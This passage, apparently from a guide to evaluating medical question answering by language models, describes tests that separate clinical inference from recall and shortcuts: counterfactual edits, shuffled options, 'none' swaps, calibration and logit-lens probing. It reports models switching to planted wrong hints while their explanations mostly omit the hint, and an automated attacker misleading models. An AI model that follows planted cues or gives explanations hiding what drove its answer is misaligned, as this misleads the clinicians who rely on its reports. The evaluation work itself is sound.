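In the cisplatin question, the cancer and the hearing loss each suggest the drug, so removing one may not change the answer. Matton and colleagues found the same problem in the cheerleader question. Removing the statement that the patient had anorexia had an effect of only 0.04 on Claude's answers, probably because her refusal to eat and her belief that she was fat still implied it. An evaluator who relied on this small effect alone would conclude that the diagnosis hardly mattered.

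As with redundant reasoning steps, the remedy is to remove related findings together as well as separately. These invented results show how that can change the conclusion:

| | Cancer type stated | Cancer type removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Hearing loss stated** | 96% answer "D" | 94% answer "D" |
| **Hearing loss removed** | 95% answer "D" | 40% answer "D" |

Removing either finding alone barely changes the share of "D" answers, but removing both lowers it by 56 points, so the model can use either one. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this with a prompt that tells the editing model to find a group of facts that jointly support the diagnosis and change only those.

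Systems may differ in which findings they need. In a transcript from *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model names cisplatin based on the bladder cancer and then treats the hearing loss as confirmation. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024), a system that looks up medical documents starts with a query about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, which returns no usable answer. It identifies cisplatin only after adding the hearing loss to its query. The evaluator should therefore test the combinations of findings on each model, because a pattern found in one may not hold for another.

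### Faulty and unnatural edits

Most of these studies used a language model or a set of rules to write the edits, because having clinicians write thousands would be slow and expensive. Matton and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's MedQA edits by hand and found errors in 10%. When GPT-4o removed a patient's sex, it deleted "man" but left "he" and "his". When it removed another patient's vital signs, it also deleted his body mass index. When it removed an ultrasound finding of a mass near the ovary, it left "this adnexal mass" in the final question, which was about the type of cell the mass came from.

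The cisplatin question has the same problem. Its last sentence, which *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reproduces, is about the drug that caused the patient's symptoms. An evaluator who removes the hearing loss and the ringing also has to change that sentence, because the patient no longer has any symptoms.

Edits meant to make a different option correct often fail. Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to write such edits for MedQA questions, and 25.3% of 900 attempts passed. MedGemma-27B did best, at 63.3%. One failed edit changed the sex of a patient with inflamed intestines, which gave no reason to choose a different option.

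The pass rate is only a rough guide to how well models can edit. To pass, the model also had to give the intended answer to its own edited question, so a good edit could fail because the model then answered wrongly. Language models judged whether the edits were plausible, and no clinician checked them. The researchers also picked the target option automatically, and no realistic edit could make some targets correct. One wrong option in the heparin question, 30 units, would be correct only for a patient weighing 1 kg. An evaluator can avoid this by having a clinician choose the target.

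An edit can also follow its instructions and still produce an implausible case. Xu and colleagues' negation rule can turn "presents with chest pain" into "does not present with chest pain", which no doctor would write to open a case. Of their two clinicians, one rated only 55% of the edited questions as fully valid and the other only 37%. Purkayastha and colleagues' software could describe a newborn's case as that of a 45-year-old. If the answer changes after an edit like this, the model may be reacting to the odd text rather than the finding. Replacing a finding with another that reads naturally, such as hearing loss with lung scarring, is safer than deleting it or just adding "not".

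### Which findings matter, and how the model combines them

Even a flawless set of edits shows only which findings the answer depends on, not what the model did with them. For example, *TARSE* (2026) includes written reasoning from two models that got the cisplatin question wrong. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5-14B both correctly identify cisplatin but then choose C, apparently because cisplatin damages the ear through free radicals. A model in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* also names cisplatin but then says that it works by inhibiting the proteasome, which is option A.

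If these models had given only a letter, an evaluator might have assumed that they failed to identify the drug. Editing the clinical findings would probably have shown that their answers depended on the hearing loss, but not that they had identified cisplatin and then made a mistake.

The same uncertainty applies to correct answers. A model that answers "D" for the man with testicular cancer and hearing loss and "C" for the one with scarred lungs may have inferred cisplatin in the first case and bleomycin in the second. It would also pass this test if it had only learned from exam questions that hearing loss after chemotherapy goes with DNA cross-linking and lung scarring with free radicals, without representing either drug. Correct answers on less familiar combinations of findings would make the second explanation less plausible, but the evaluator has to look at the model's hidden states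 to find out whether it represented "cisplatin" at all.

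## Changing the options and the wording to detect recall and test-taking tricks

A model can also pick the right letter while making little use of the patient's findings. It may remember the published question, work out the answer from the options, or follow a cue in the prompt. An evaluator with text access alone can test for all of these:

| Route to the answer | Test | Result that would expose it |
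|---|---|---|
| Remembering the question | Reword it | Accuracy falls although the medicine is the same |
| Remembering the question | Use questions written after the model's training data ends | Accuracy is lower than on equally hard published questions |
| Remembering the question | Give the first half and ask for the rest | The model reproduces the original wording |
| Using the options | Shuffle them | The model keeps the letter and not the content |
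| Using the options | Hide the vignette | The model still beats guessing |
| Using the options | Ask for a free-text answer | The model is right only when it sees the options |
| Using the options | Replace the right option with "none of the other answers" | The model picks a wrong option |
| Following a cue | Plant a wrong hint | The answer moves to the hinted option |

Every one of these results can have another cause, so the tests need controls.

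### Remembering the question

MedQA's questions have been online for years. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. For 13.8% of them, they found much of the question's text along with the right answer. This was true of five of the nine anatomy questions and three of the nine medical genetics questions. A model may not have learned what is on these pages, so the evaluator has to test the model itself.

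Reddy and Karmakar also had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other also described key terms indirectly. The average accuracy of six older models was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the first version and 54.5% on the second. This drop is weak evidence of recall, because GPT-4o did 9 points better on the first version than on the originals, and an indirect description adds a step for any reader. For example, if a question describes bladder cancer without naming it, the reader has to identify the cancer before working out the answer. A clinician should check that each reworded question has the same answer as the original and is about as hard.

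New questions avoid the problem of rewording, but they may differ in difficulty. *From Small to Large* includes 303 questions that MedBullets, an exam-preparation question bank, put online from April 2022 onwards. All fourteen models scored lower on them than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. The gap could mean that the models had memorized MedQA questions, but the MedBullets questions prepare students for later stages of the licensing exam and may be harder. Most of the models came out in 2025 or 2026, so they could have been trained on these questions too.

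A cleaner comparison would use a new set containing only questions written after the model's cut-off date (20 April 2026 for GPT-6 Sol) and have doctors answer both the old and new sets. If the model's score drops much more than the doctors' scores, recall is a likely reason.

The most direct test of recall is to have a model finish a question from its first half. *From Small to Large* reports this test for twelve models on 180 questions, 70 of them from MedQA. Each model completed every question twice, once with the name of the dataset in the prompt and once without it. The average ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, was 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without it. Of the 2,160 completions in each condition, only 10 were nearly word for word with the name and 4 without it.

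The models therefore could not recite most of these questions on request, though they may not always have tried. When *KMMMU* (2026) gave models the first 35% of each Korean exam question, they usually did not attempt a faithful continuation. A model could also remember the answer to a question without being able to recite the question. *EarlyDx* (2026) points out that no test of a model's output can rule out this kind of exposure.

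Two controls make the completion test more informative:

- **Text that the model has not seen.** Medical texts share stock phrases, so some overlap is normal. For *EarlyDx*, researchers compared each completion with a randomly chosen report as well as with the real one. On non-public Chinese medical text, *MedFact* (2025) reports ROUGE-L scores below 14.4 out of 100, but a different language and type of text make that a poor baseline for MedQA.
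- **Text that the model has seen.** *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes tests of Meditron-7B, a medical model, on clinical guidelines from its own training data. It repeated a run of 30 tokens in about 10% of cases. If a model fails to recite even text that it certainly saw, its failure on MedQA means little.

A looser test shows the model only the four options and asks it to write the question. In *From Small to Large*, another language model compared the results with the original questions and judged that Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 30% of MedQA questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 29%. But most of these successes probably came from inference. The options in the cisplatin question, for example, are four ways a cancer drug can work, so anyone with medical training could guess the topic. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful attempts in two separate runs, and in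 both it rated 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge.

### Working from the options

Shuffling the options can expose a model that has memorized the correct letter or is biased toward a particular one. If the correct option, "cross-linking DNA", moves from D to A, the model's answer should change to A. Four rotations are best, because each option then appears once in each position. A model that has memorized the words "cross-linking DNA" will still pass this test, because the words don't change.

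Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, combined several changes of this kind. They gave 11 models 1,259 MedQA questions, plus questions from two other sets, in seven versions:

1. The original question.
2. The right option always at D.
3. Options without letters.
4. Roman numerals in place of letters.
5. An instruction to select the three wrong options.
6. "None of the provided options" in place of the right option.
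7. No options, with the final sentence rewritten as an open question.

Their first score, ReAcc, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. The second, ReCon, is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, whether right or wrong. These are the results on MedQA:

| Model | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.4% | 67.6% |
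| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.0% | 37.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 2.5% | 5.8% |

Much of the pattern in these low scores comes from a single version of the questions, in which "None of the provided options" is the right answer. ReAcc can never be higher than a model's accuracy on its worst version. Across all three question sets, GPT-5-mini got 64% right on the "none" version and 81% to 91% on each of the others. MedGemma-4B got about 70% of the open questions right but only 6% of the "none" version. Its very low ReAcc mostly reflects that it almost never chose "none".

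Some of the inconsistency may also be due to chance, since Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version only once and left the reasoning models at their default settings, which usually involve some randomness. All the models could reason before answering, so these scores do not cover letter-only replies.

Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the question and showed three models only the options. On MedQA, the models got 35% to 44% right in the versions that kept the right option, compared with 25% for guessing. The options therefore contain clues to the answer, or the models recognise some questions from their options. This result doesn't show that a model relies on the options when it can also read the vignette.

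*MedQA-MM* (2026) describes a way to separate recall from test-taking tricks. The researchers trained a small model on answer options alone and kept the test questions out of its training data. If such a model beats guessing on the test, the options probably contain patterns that give away the answer, such as correct options that tend to be longer than the others.

Questions with no answer are another useful check. MetaMedQA includes 100 questions about an organ that does not exist, where the right response is "I don't know or cannot answer". Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that the decision model Jev chose a specific medical answer for 52 of them and "I don't know" for 10. Those 52 answers cannot have come from medical knowledge of the organ. But Jev was given no indication that some questions were unanswerable, and a student in an exam might guess too.

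### Asking for the answer in free text

Removing the options prevents the model from comparing them. In *From Small to Large*, the average accuracy of twelve models on MedQA fell from 88.0% to 59.3% when they had to answer in their own words. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94.7% to 76.5%, and MedGemma-27B from 92.0% to 56.1%.

The researchers suggest that much of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options. Their results probably overstate how much, because they removed the options without rewriting the questions, and a question that asks "which of the following" can have several good answers without the list. Some models also reasoned less when the options were removed. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without them, so much of its drop from 91.9% to 55.2% may be due to the reduced reasoning.

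GPT-OSS-120B's score on free-text questions depends heavily on the test method. It answered 57% correctly in *From Small to Large* but about 83% in the tests by Cocchieri and colleagues. Each figure is an average over several question sets, of which the two studies shared MedQA and MedMCQA (Indian entrance exam questions). Cocchieri and colleagues rewrote the final sentence of each question and discarded questions that depended on their answer options. They also had a second language model recheck answers that matched no option and accept any that were medically valid.

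If a model normally answers with one letter, the evaluator should ask it for a short phrase with no explanation. A clinician should list every acceptable answer beforehand. For example, "it forms bonds between DNA strands" should count as correct on the cisplatin question.

### When the right option is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of the "none" test in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer. Six models answered both versions with step-by-step prompts. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.

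The edited version of a question is harder than the original even for someone who reasons well, so a model that truly reasons could still lose points on it. Bedi and colleagues argue that such a model should keep its score, because the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions. But a doctor answering the original can look for the option that fits, while in the edited question she has to be confident that all three remaining options are wrong. Suppose she recognises a right option 95% of the time and correctly rejects any given wrong option 95% of the time. She would score 95% on the originals and, if her errors were independent, 0.95³ or 86% on the edited questions. That 9-point drop is about the same as DeepSeek-R1's and involves no recall or test-taking tricks.

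Llama-3.3-70B's 38-point drop is much harder to explain this way, but it still doesn't show how the model reached its answers to the original questions. A model may avoid choosing "none". When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question, GPT-5-mini scored 3.5% on the "none" version of MedQA, far below chance, so it almost always picks a specific option when it sees only the options. It may do the same when it is unsure about a real case.

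Faulty questions can add to the drop. Bedi and colleagues left about a third of the edited questions out of their test set. Many MedQA questions ask for the best next step, and when the edit removes the best option, the second best may be a reasonable answer. Cocchieri and colleagues made this edit to every question without a similar check by a clinician, so some of the answers they marked wrong may be defensible.

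Current models still score lower when the correct answer is "None of the above". On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning got 94.6% of ordinary questions right but 73.9% of the 115 questions with that answer. Jev scored 86.5% and 53.9%. The two sets contain different questions, so part of the gap may come from their difficulty.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. After the questions were edited, models gave wrong answers to 94% of the MedQA questions they had first answered correctly. The edits included a "none" swap and five other kinds, such as misleading remarks and impossible measurements. An automated attacker chose among them for up to five rounds to make the model fail. If each round succeeded 60% of the time, three rounds would be enough for a failure rate of 94% (1 − 0.4³).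 The result shows that a persistent attacker can mislead these models, but it provides very little evidence about how they answer ordinary exam questions.

None of these studies tested people on the same edited questions. A human baseline would show how much harder the edit makes them. There are also cheaper controls:

- Replace a wrong option with "none of the other answers" and keep the right one. A drop here comes from the unfamiliar option.
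- Reword the right option, for example as "forms bonds between DNA strands". A drop here suggests that the model was matching familiar words.
- Make the "none" swap on both published and newly written questions. If accuracy falls by 22 points on the published ones and 20 on the new ones, recall can explain very little of the drop.

A stable score doesn't prove clinical inference either. A model that only associates bladder cancer chemotherapy with DNA would still answer the cisplatin question correctly if the options were shuffled, labeled with Roman numerals, or replaced by a free-text response. The same association could even work on the "none" version, because the other three options do not mention DNA.

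### Following cues in the prompt

Afolabi and colleagues tested two kinds of cue on the 100 MedQA questions from their redaction experiment. In the first test, they put three worked examples before each question, all with B as the right answer. When the right answer to the actual question was not B, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. However, three examples are a weak cue, and most of these questions were easy for the models.

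In the second test, they added a line to the prompt that named one option as correct. The effect was large:

| Model | Followed a wrong hint | Fall in accuracy with wrong hints |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points |

Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. An evaluator who sees only the answer letter cannot see whether the hint was mentioned, but can still measure how often the letter changes.

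These results show that the models will switch from a right answer when the prompt names another one. They don't show that the original answers came from cues, since the original prompts contained no hint. A model may also treat the hint as information from a user who has seen the answer key. A weaker hint, such as a remark that a student chose B, would better test whether the model weighs the hint against the clinical evidence. The evaluator should also check the ordinary prompt for accidental cues, such as a sample reply that always shows the same letter.

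### Checking the facts separately

When a model gets a question wrong, it may lack a fact or fail to use one it has. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to separate these two causes. They gave six models short clinical descriptions and asked whether a statement followed from the description, contradicted it, or did neither. For each item, they also asked the models to judge two statements about the underlying medical knowledge, one true and one false.

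In one item, a woman with severe kidney disease takes a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin. The main statement is that the treatment should control her blood sugar and protect her heart and kidneys. The true knowledge statement is that this dose is unsafe for her because her kidney disease raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. Across all items, the models averaged 91.8% on the knowledge statements and 25% on the main task. On items about drugs and doses, o3 scored at least 97% on the knowledge statements but 0% on the main task, whether it answered directly or step by step.

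Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't apply it reliably. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, the knowledge statement already links the patient's kidneys to the danger of the drug, which is much of the inference the model would otherwise have to make. Second, the answer key for the main task is questionable. It marks the metformin statement as a contradiction, which Jullien and colleagues define as two statements that cannot both be true, but an unsafe dose could still lower the patient's blood sugar. In another example, they praise a model for answering "neutral", although their template gives "contradiction" as the right label. A score of 0%, when guessing would give 33%, suggests that o3 interpreted the labels differently.

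The idea is still useful for one-letter answers if the questions ask for facts without revealing the inference. For the cisplatin question, the evaluator could ask in separate conversations which drug for bladder cancer often damages hearing, and how cisplatin kills tumour cells. The model should answer in free text, several times and with different wordings. The results can then be compared with its letter:

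| | Model answers "D" | Model answers another letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows both facts** | It could have made the inference | It probably failed to combine the facts, or misread the question |
| **Lacks one of the facts** | It probably used another route | The missing fact may explain the error |

A correct answer of "D" is most informative when the model repeatedly fails one of the fact questions. If it fails the question about how cisplatin works, it is unlikely to have used that fact to reach "D". If it answers both fact questions correctly, it may have made the intended inference, recalled the answer, or used a shortcut.

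## Reading the probabilities behind the answer letter

A model that outputs only "D" has also computed scores for A, B and C. An evaluator who can get these scores can see how close another option came, and whether an edit to the question moved the model towards that option without changing the answer letter.

### From scores to a margin

Suppose the logits for the cisplatin question are 12 for D, 10 for B, 8 for A and 7 for C, and no other token has a noticeable score. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the evaluator can subtract 12 from each one before taking exponentials:

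| Option | Logit | Exponential after subtracting 12 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, cross-linking DNA | 12 | 1.000 | 0.86 |
| B, overstabilising microtubules | 10 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| A, inhibiting the proteasome | 8 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| C, generating free radicals | 7 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

The exponentials add up to 1.160, and dividing each one by this total gives its probability.

The logit difference is one option's score minus another's. Here D leads B by 2. An evaluator who has only the probabilities can still calculate it, because the total cancels out:

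logit difference = z_D − z_B = ln p(D) − ln p(B)

Now suppose the evaluator removes the ringing and the hearing loss. D is still the right answer, so the evaluator learns very little if the model still chooses it. But if D's logit falls to 11 and B's rises to 10.5, D's lead shrinks from 2 to 0.5 and its probability falls from 0.86 to 0.60. Removing the two symptoms therefore changed the scores even though the answer stayed the same.

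The logit difference is especially useful when the model is nearly certain. If D's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99 and B has all the remaining probability, the logit difference between D and B drops from 6.9 to 4.6, although D's probability has changed by only 0.009. KL divergence measures the change across all the options, while the logit difference compares two that the evaluator picks in advance. For the man with testicular cancer, these would be D and C, since hearing loss should favour D and lung scarring should favour C.

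Almost any edit moves the scores a little, so the evaluator also needs to try edits that shouldn't affect the answer, such as changing the man's age from 67 to 72. If those move D's lead by at most 0.4 and removing the hearing loss lowers it by 1.5, the hearing loss probably mattered. This drop, like a change in the answer letter, does not show whether the model inferred cisplatin.

### Whether the probabilities track correctness

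*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 MedQA questions. Each model had to give a letter and then rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with no other comment. The researchers compared this rating with the probability of the letter using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

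| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

For all nine models, the letter probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. One reason is that the models nearly always stated a multiple of five above 80, so their ratings varied too little to be useful. When GPT-4o's letter probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions, so it might work slightly less well on new ones.

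Newer models seem to state their confidence more accurately. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions. They grouped the answers into bins by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

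The calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, against 0.127 for GPT-4o. Boie and colleagues did not collect letter probabilities, so their results cannot show whether stated confidence is now as reliable. A model can also have a low calibration error when its stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5.

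Letter probabilities can rank answers fairly well and still be much too high. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 1,552 questions from the Spanish residency exam, with each question answered in a single forward pass. The AUROC was 0.76 to 0.80, so the probabilities were fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. But average confidence was 91% to 99%, while accuracy was only 62% to 76%. In nearly every confidence bin below 90%, fewer than half of the answers were right.

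Temperature scaling can correct much of this overconfidence. It divides every logit by the same number, chosen using questions with known answers. Dividing the example's logits by 2 lowers D's probability from 0.86 to 0.63 but leaves the order of the options unchanged, so scaling cannot fix a poor ranking of answers. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) reports that temperature scaling cut the calibration error of PubMedBERT, an older medical model, from 0.255 to 0.081 on MedMCQA.

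Even a well-calibrated probability only estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and a model can give a right answer with wrong reasons. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also asked their models to justify accepting or rejecting each option. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers came with at least one clinically wrong reason for rejecting another option. The models' letter probabilities were no lower on those questions. A language model graded the reasons and made some mistakes, so the percentages are uncertain. The justifications also may not describe how the models chose their original letters, because they came from a separate run, and asking for them lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy from 77% to 62% on the same questions.

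### Getting probabilities from commercial services

In May 2024, Claude and Gemini did not return token probabilities through their interfaces, so Bentegeac and colleagues left them out of their study. OpenAI's models did, but Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho got incomplete probability data for GPT-6 Sol in 2026. Before planning a study, the evaluator should send a test request to the exact model and check that it returns a probability for each of the four answer letters.

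Some services list only the most likely tokens. If B is missing from the list, its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed, so D leads B by at least the gap between D and that token. If a service returns no probabilities, the evaluator can estimate them from repeated replies, as Matton and colleagues did. With 50 independent replies, an estimate of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 0.60 but not a fall from 0.999 to 0.99.

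For a reasoning model, the letter's probability can be misleading. If the model's hidden reasoning ends with "so the answer is D", the model will then give D a probability close to 1, however uncertain it was at the start. The evaluator has to suppress the reasoning to measure a direct answer.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

With an open-weight model, the evaluator can follow the scores from layer to layer. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens for this in 2020. The evaluator takes these steps:

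1. Run the question with a prompt that ends where the letter belongs, and save the hidden state at the last position after every layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the numbers, to each saved state.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, the weights that normally turn the last hidden state into logits.
4. Record the scores of A, B, C and D at each layer, and the highest-scoring tokens overall.

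As a formula, where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ and W is the unembedding matrix:

z_ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

At the last layer, this gives the model's actual logits. At earlier layers, it gives the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing. But as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

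A middle layer may also represent information differently from the last one, so the unembedding matrix can misread it. The tuned lens corrects for this by adding a small translator for each layer, which learns to match the model's final prediction while the model itself stays fixed:

z_ℓ = W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here A_ℓ is a learned matrix and b_ℓ is a learned list of numbers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on ordinary text in a 12-layer model. At the seventh layer, the logit lens predicted the next token correctly 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%. At the last layer, both scored 39.0%. The logit lens therefore missed some of the information in the middle layers. However, the tuned lens's translator may learn to predict the final answer from features that correlate with it, before the model has computed that answer.

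A newer version, the J-lens, replaces the learned translator with a measurement of how small changes in a middle layer affect the last layer on average. Ready-made J-lenses exist for some Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) made its own for the instruction-tuned Gemma model it studied, because the available one came from the base model. An evaluator should check that a lens matches the exact model under test.

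### How early the answer appears

Basu and Chakraborty used the logit lens on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as it solved 15 arithmetic word problems. The model's top token settled at layer 7 of 28. They conclude that the model's answer is fixed after a quarter of its layers, and connect this to earlier findings that models' answers are fixed before their reasoning ends.

Fifteen problems are too few to support a general claim, and none of them were medical. Basu and Chakraborty also do not report which token position they examined, so the top token that settled at an early layer could have been a space or part of the answer's formatting. If they examined the final answer after the written steps, the model may only have been copying a number it had already written. In that case, settling at an early layer would not mean that the answer came before the reasoning.

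They also found that the hidden states of the written steps were most similar to those of the answer at layer 26, and they infer that the steps reached the answer too late to affect it. But the similarity could peak there even if information from the steps reached the answer much earlier.

Multiple-choice questions give a different result. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four models that had to answer with only a letter. They located the layer at which the eventual answer rose most sharply in the ranking of the four letters. These are the results for 100 common-sense questions:

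| Model | Layer of the sharpest rise | Accuracy before that layer | Accuracy from that layer on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The letter therefore emerged 56% to 80% of the way through the layers, much later than layer 7 of 28. But the model may have chosen an option by its content, such as "cross-linking DNA", in an earlier layer and converted it to "D" later. Results with different labels support this distinction between choosing an option and producing its label. On a set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 70% after layer 25 to a final 72% when the labels were letters, but from 57% to 77% when they were Roman numerals.

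If a model settles on an answer early, it might have recalled the answer or inferred it quickly. One of the four question sets came out after Llama and Mistral had finished training. Mistral's answer letters emerged at layer 20 on this set, as they did on the other three. Llama's emerged at layer 23 instead of 18. The layer at which the letter emerges does not seem to be a good way to separate questions a model could have memorised from new ones.

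The layer at which a model settles on its answer does not reliably show whether the answer is wrong. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that the correlation between being wrong and settling in a later layer was positive in 97% of comparisons but below 0.3 in 80% of them.

### The lens on clinical cases

Marinescu and colleagues noted in 2025 that few interpretability studies had looked at medical knowledge, and there is still little medical evidence on the logit lens. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 144 dangerous cases in which Qwen 2.5 7B had to recognise that a patient needed urgent help. (Sanjay Basu is not the Basu of Basu and Chakraborty.) The study tracked six words, including "emergency" and "ambulance", through all 28 layers. In the 65 cases that the model handled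 correctly, the words' average rank improved from about 118,600th to 13,400th, but only one of these cases had any of the words in the top 100 by the last layer.

Yet a probe trained on the same model's hidden states separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Writing style may have helped the probe, because one physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases for the study but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. Even so, the absence of "emergency" from the top tokens is weak evidence that the model missed the danger, because the lens was applied just before the first word of a free-text reply, and few replies start with "emergency".

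The same caution applies to "cisplatin" in the bladder cancer question. If the model splits the name into several tokens, the evaluator can look for the first one, as in *Silent Dissent*. The evaluator should compare cisplatin's rank with the ranks of other cancer drugs in the same question, and with its rank in questions about other treatments. If cisplatin ranks high only in the bladder cancer question, that would suggest that the model represents the drug, but not that its answer depends on the drug.

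Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the letters themselves. They gave three models 60 cases with four options, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). They then split the hidden states into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic, and estimated each feature's direct contribution to a letter's logit:

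contribution = strength of the feature × how strongly its direction raises the letter's logit

The features identified as medical were active while the models read the patient's story but inactive where the models chose the answer letter. In the two Gemma models, features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions made up 92% to 93% of the total contribution to the score, regardless of whether each feature raised or lowered it.

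The result shows that a letter's score can depend heavily on how the question presents its answers. It does not show that the choice was 92% non-medical. The researchers tracked only three medical features per layer, and the answer instructions included the four care options, so a feature that responds to those instructions could still carry a medical judgement. A probe could also detect emergencies at the point where the Gemma models chose the letter, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger one.

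### Separating the medicine from the letter

A model may favour one letter whatever it stands for. To measure this, the evaluator can swap the contents of two options. Suppose DNA cross-linking leads microtubules by 2 when it is option D and microtubules are option B, but the two are level after the swap. If the medical preference and the letter preference simply add up, then:

medical preference = (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1

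preference for D over B = (2 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1

Half of D's original lead came from its letter. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and averaging each option's score over all 24 orders removes most of the letter's effect.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested all 23 alternative orders of the answer options for each of their 60 cases. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, got 55.0% right with the original order and an average of 69.8% with the others. It usually kept the same recommendation when the letters moved, so it wasn't simply favouring one letter. Its preferences among the recommendations somehow interacted with the original order, which an evaluator using only that order would not have noticed.

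The evaluator can also avoid letters by scoring the text of each option. A language model gives every token a probability, so the log probability of an option is the sum over its tokens. Common phrases score well whatever the question, so the evaluator should subtract the score that the same text gets without the patient's story:

gain = ln p(option text | vignette and question) − ln p(option text | question alone)

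In this invented example, the raw scores favour the wrong option but the gains favour the right one:

| Option text | With the vignette | Without the vignette | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-linking DNA | −6.0 | −9.0 | 3.0 |
| Generating free radicals | −5.0 | −5.5 | 0.5 |

If an interface returns only text, the evaluator can ask for the wording of the chosen option instead of its letter, as in the prompts for *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026). The reply still doesn't show how close the other options came to being chosen.

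A last control is to change the vignette and keep the options. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a shuffled-question control for a model that processes the question and each option separately. For the cisplatin question, the evaluator could substitute other patients' vignettes and average the results. If DNA cross-linking leads by 1.0 with the original vignette and by 0.8 with unrelated ones, the patient's findings contributed only 0.2 of that lead.

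Another test shuffles the words within the original vignette, which keeps "bladder" and "chemotherapy" but destroys most of the sentences' meaning. If the answer keeps its lead in probability, loose associations between words may be enough to produce it, although a capable model might still reconstruct the case from the scrambled text.

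## Training probes to find an unstated diagnosis in the hidden states

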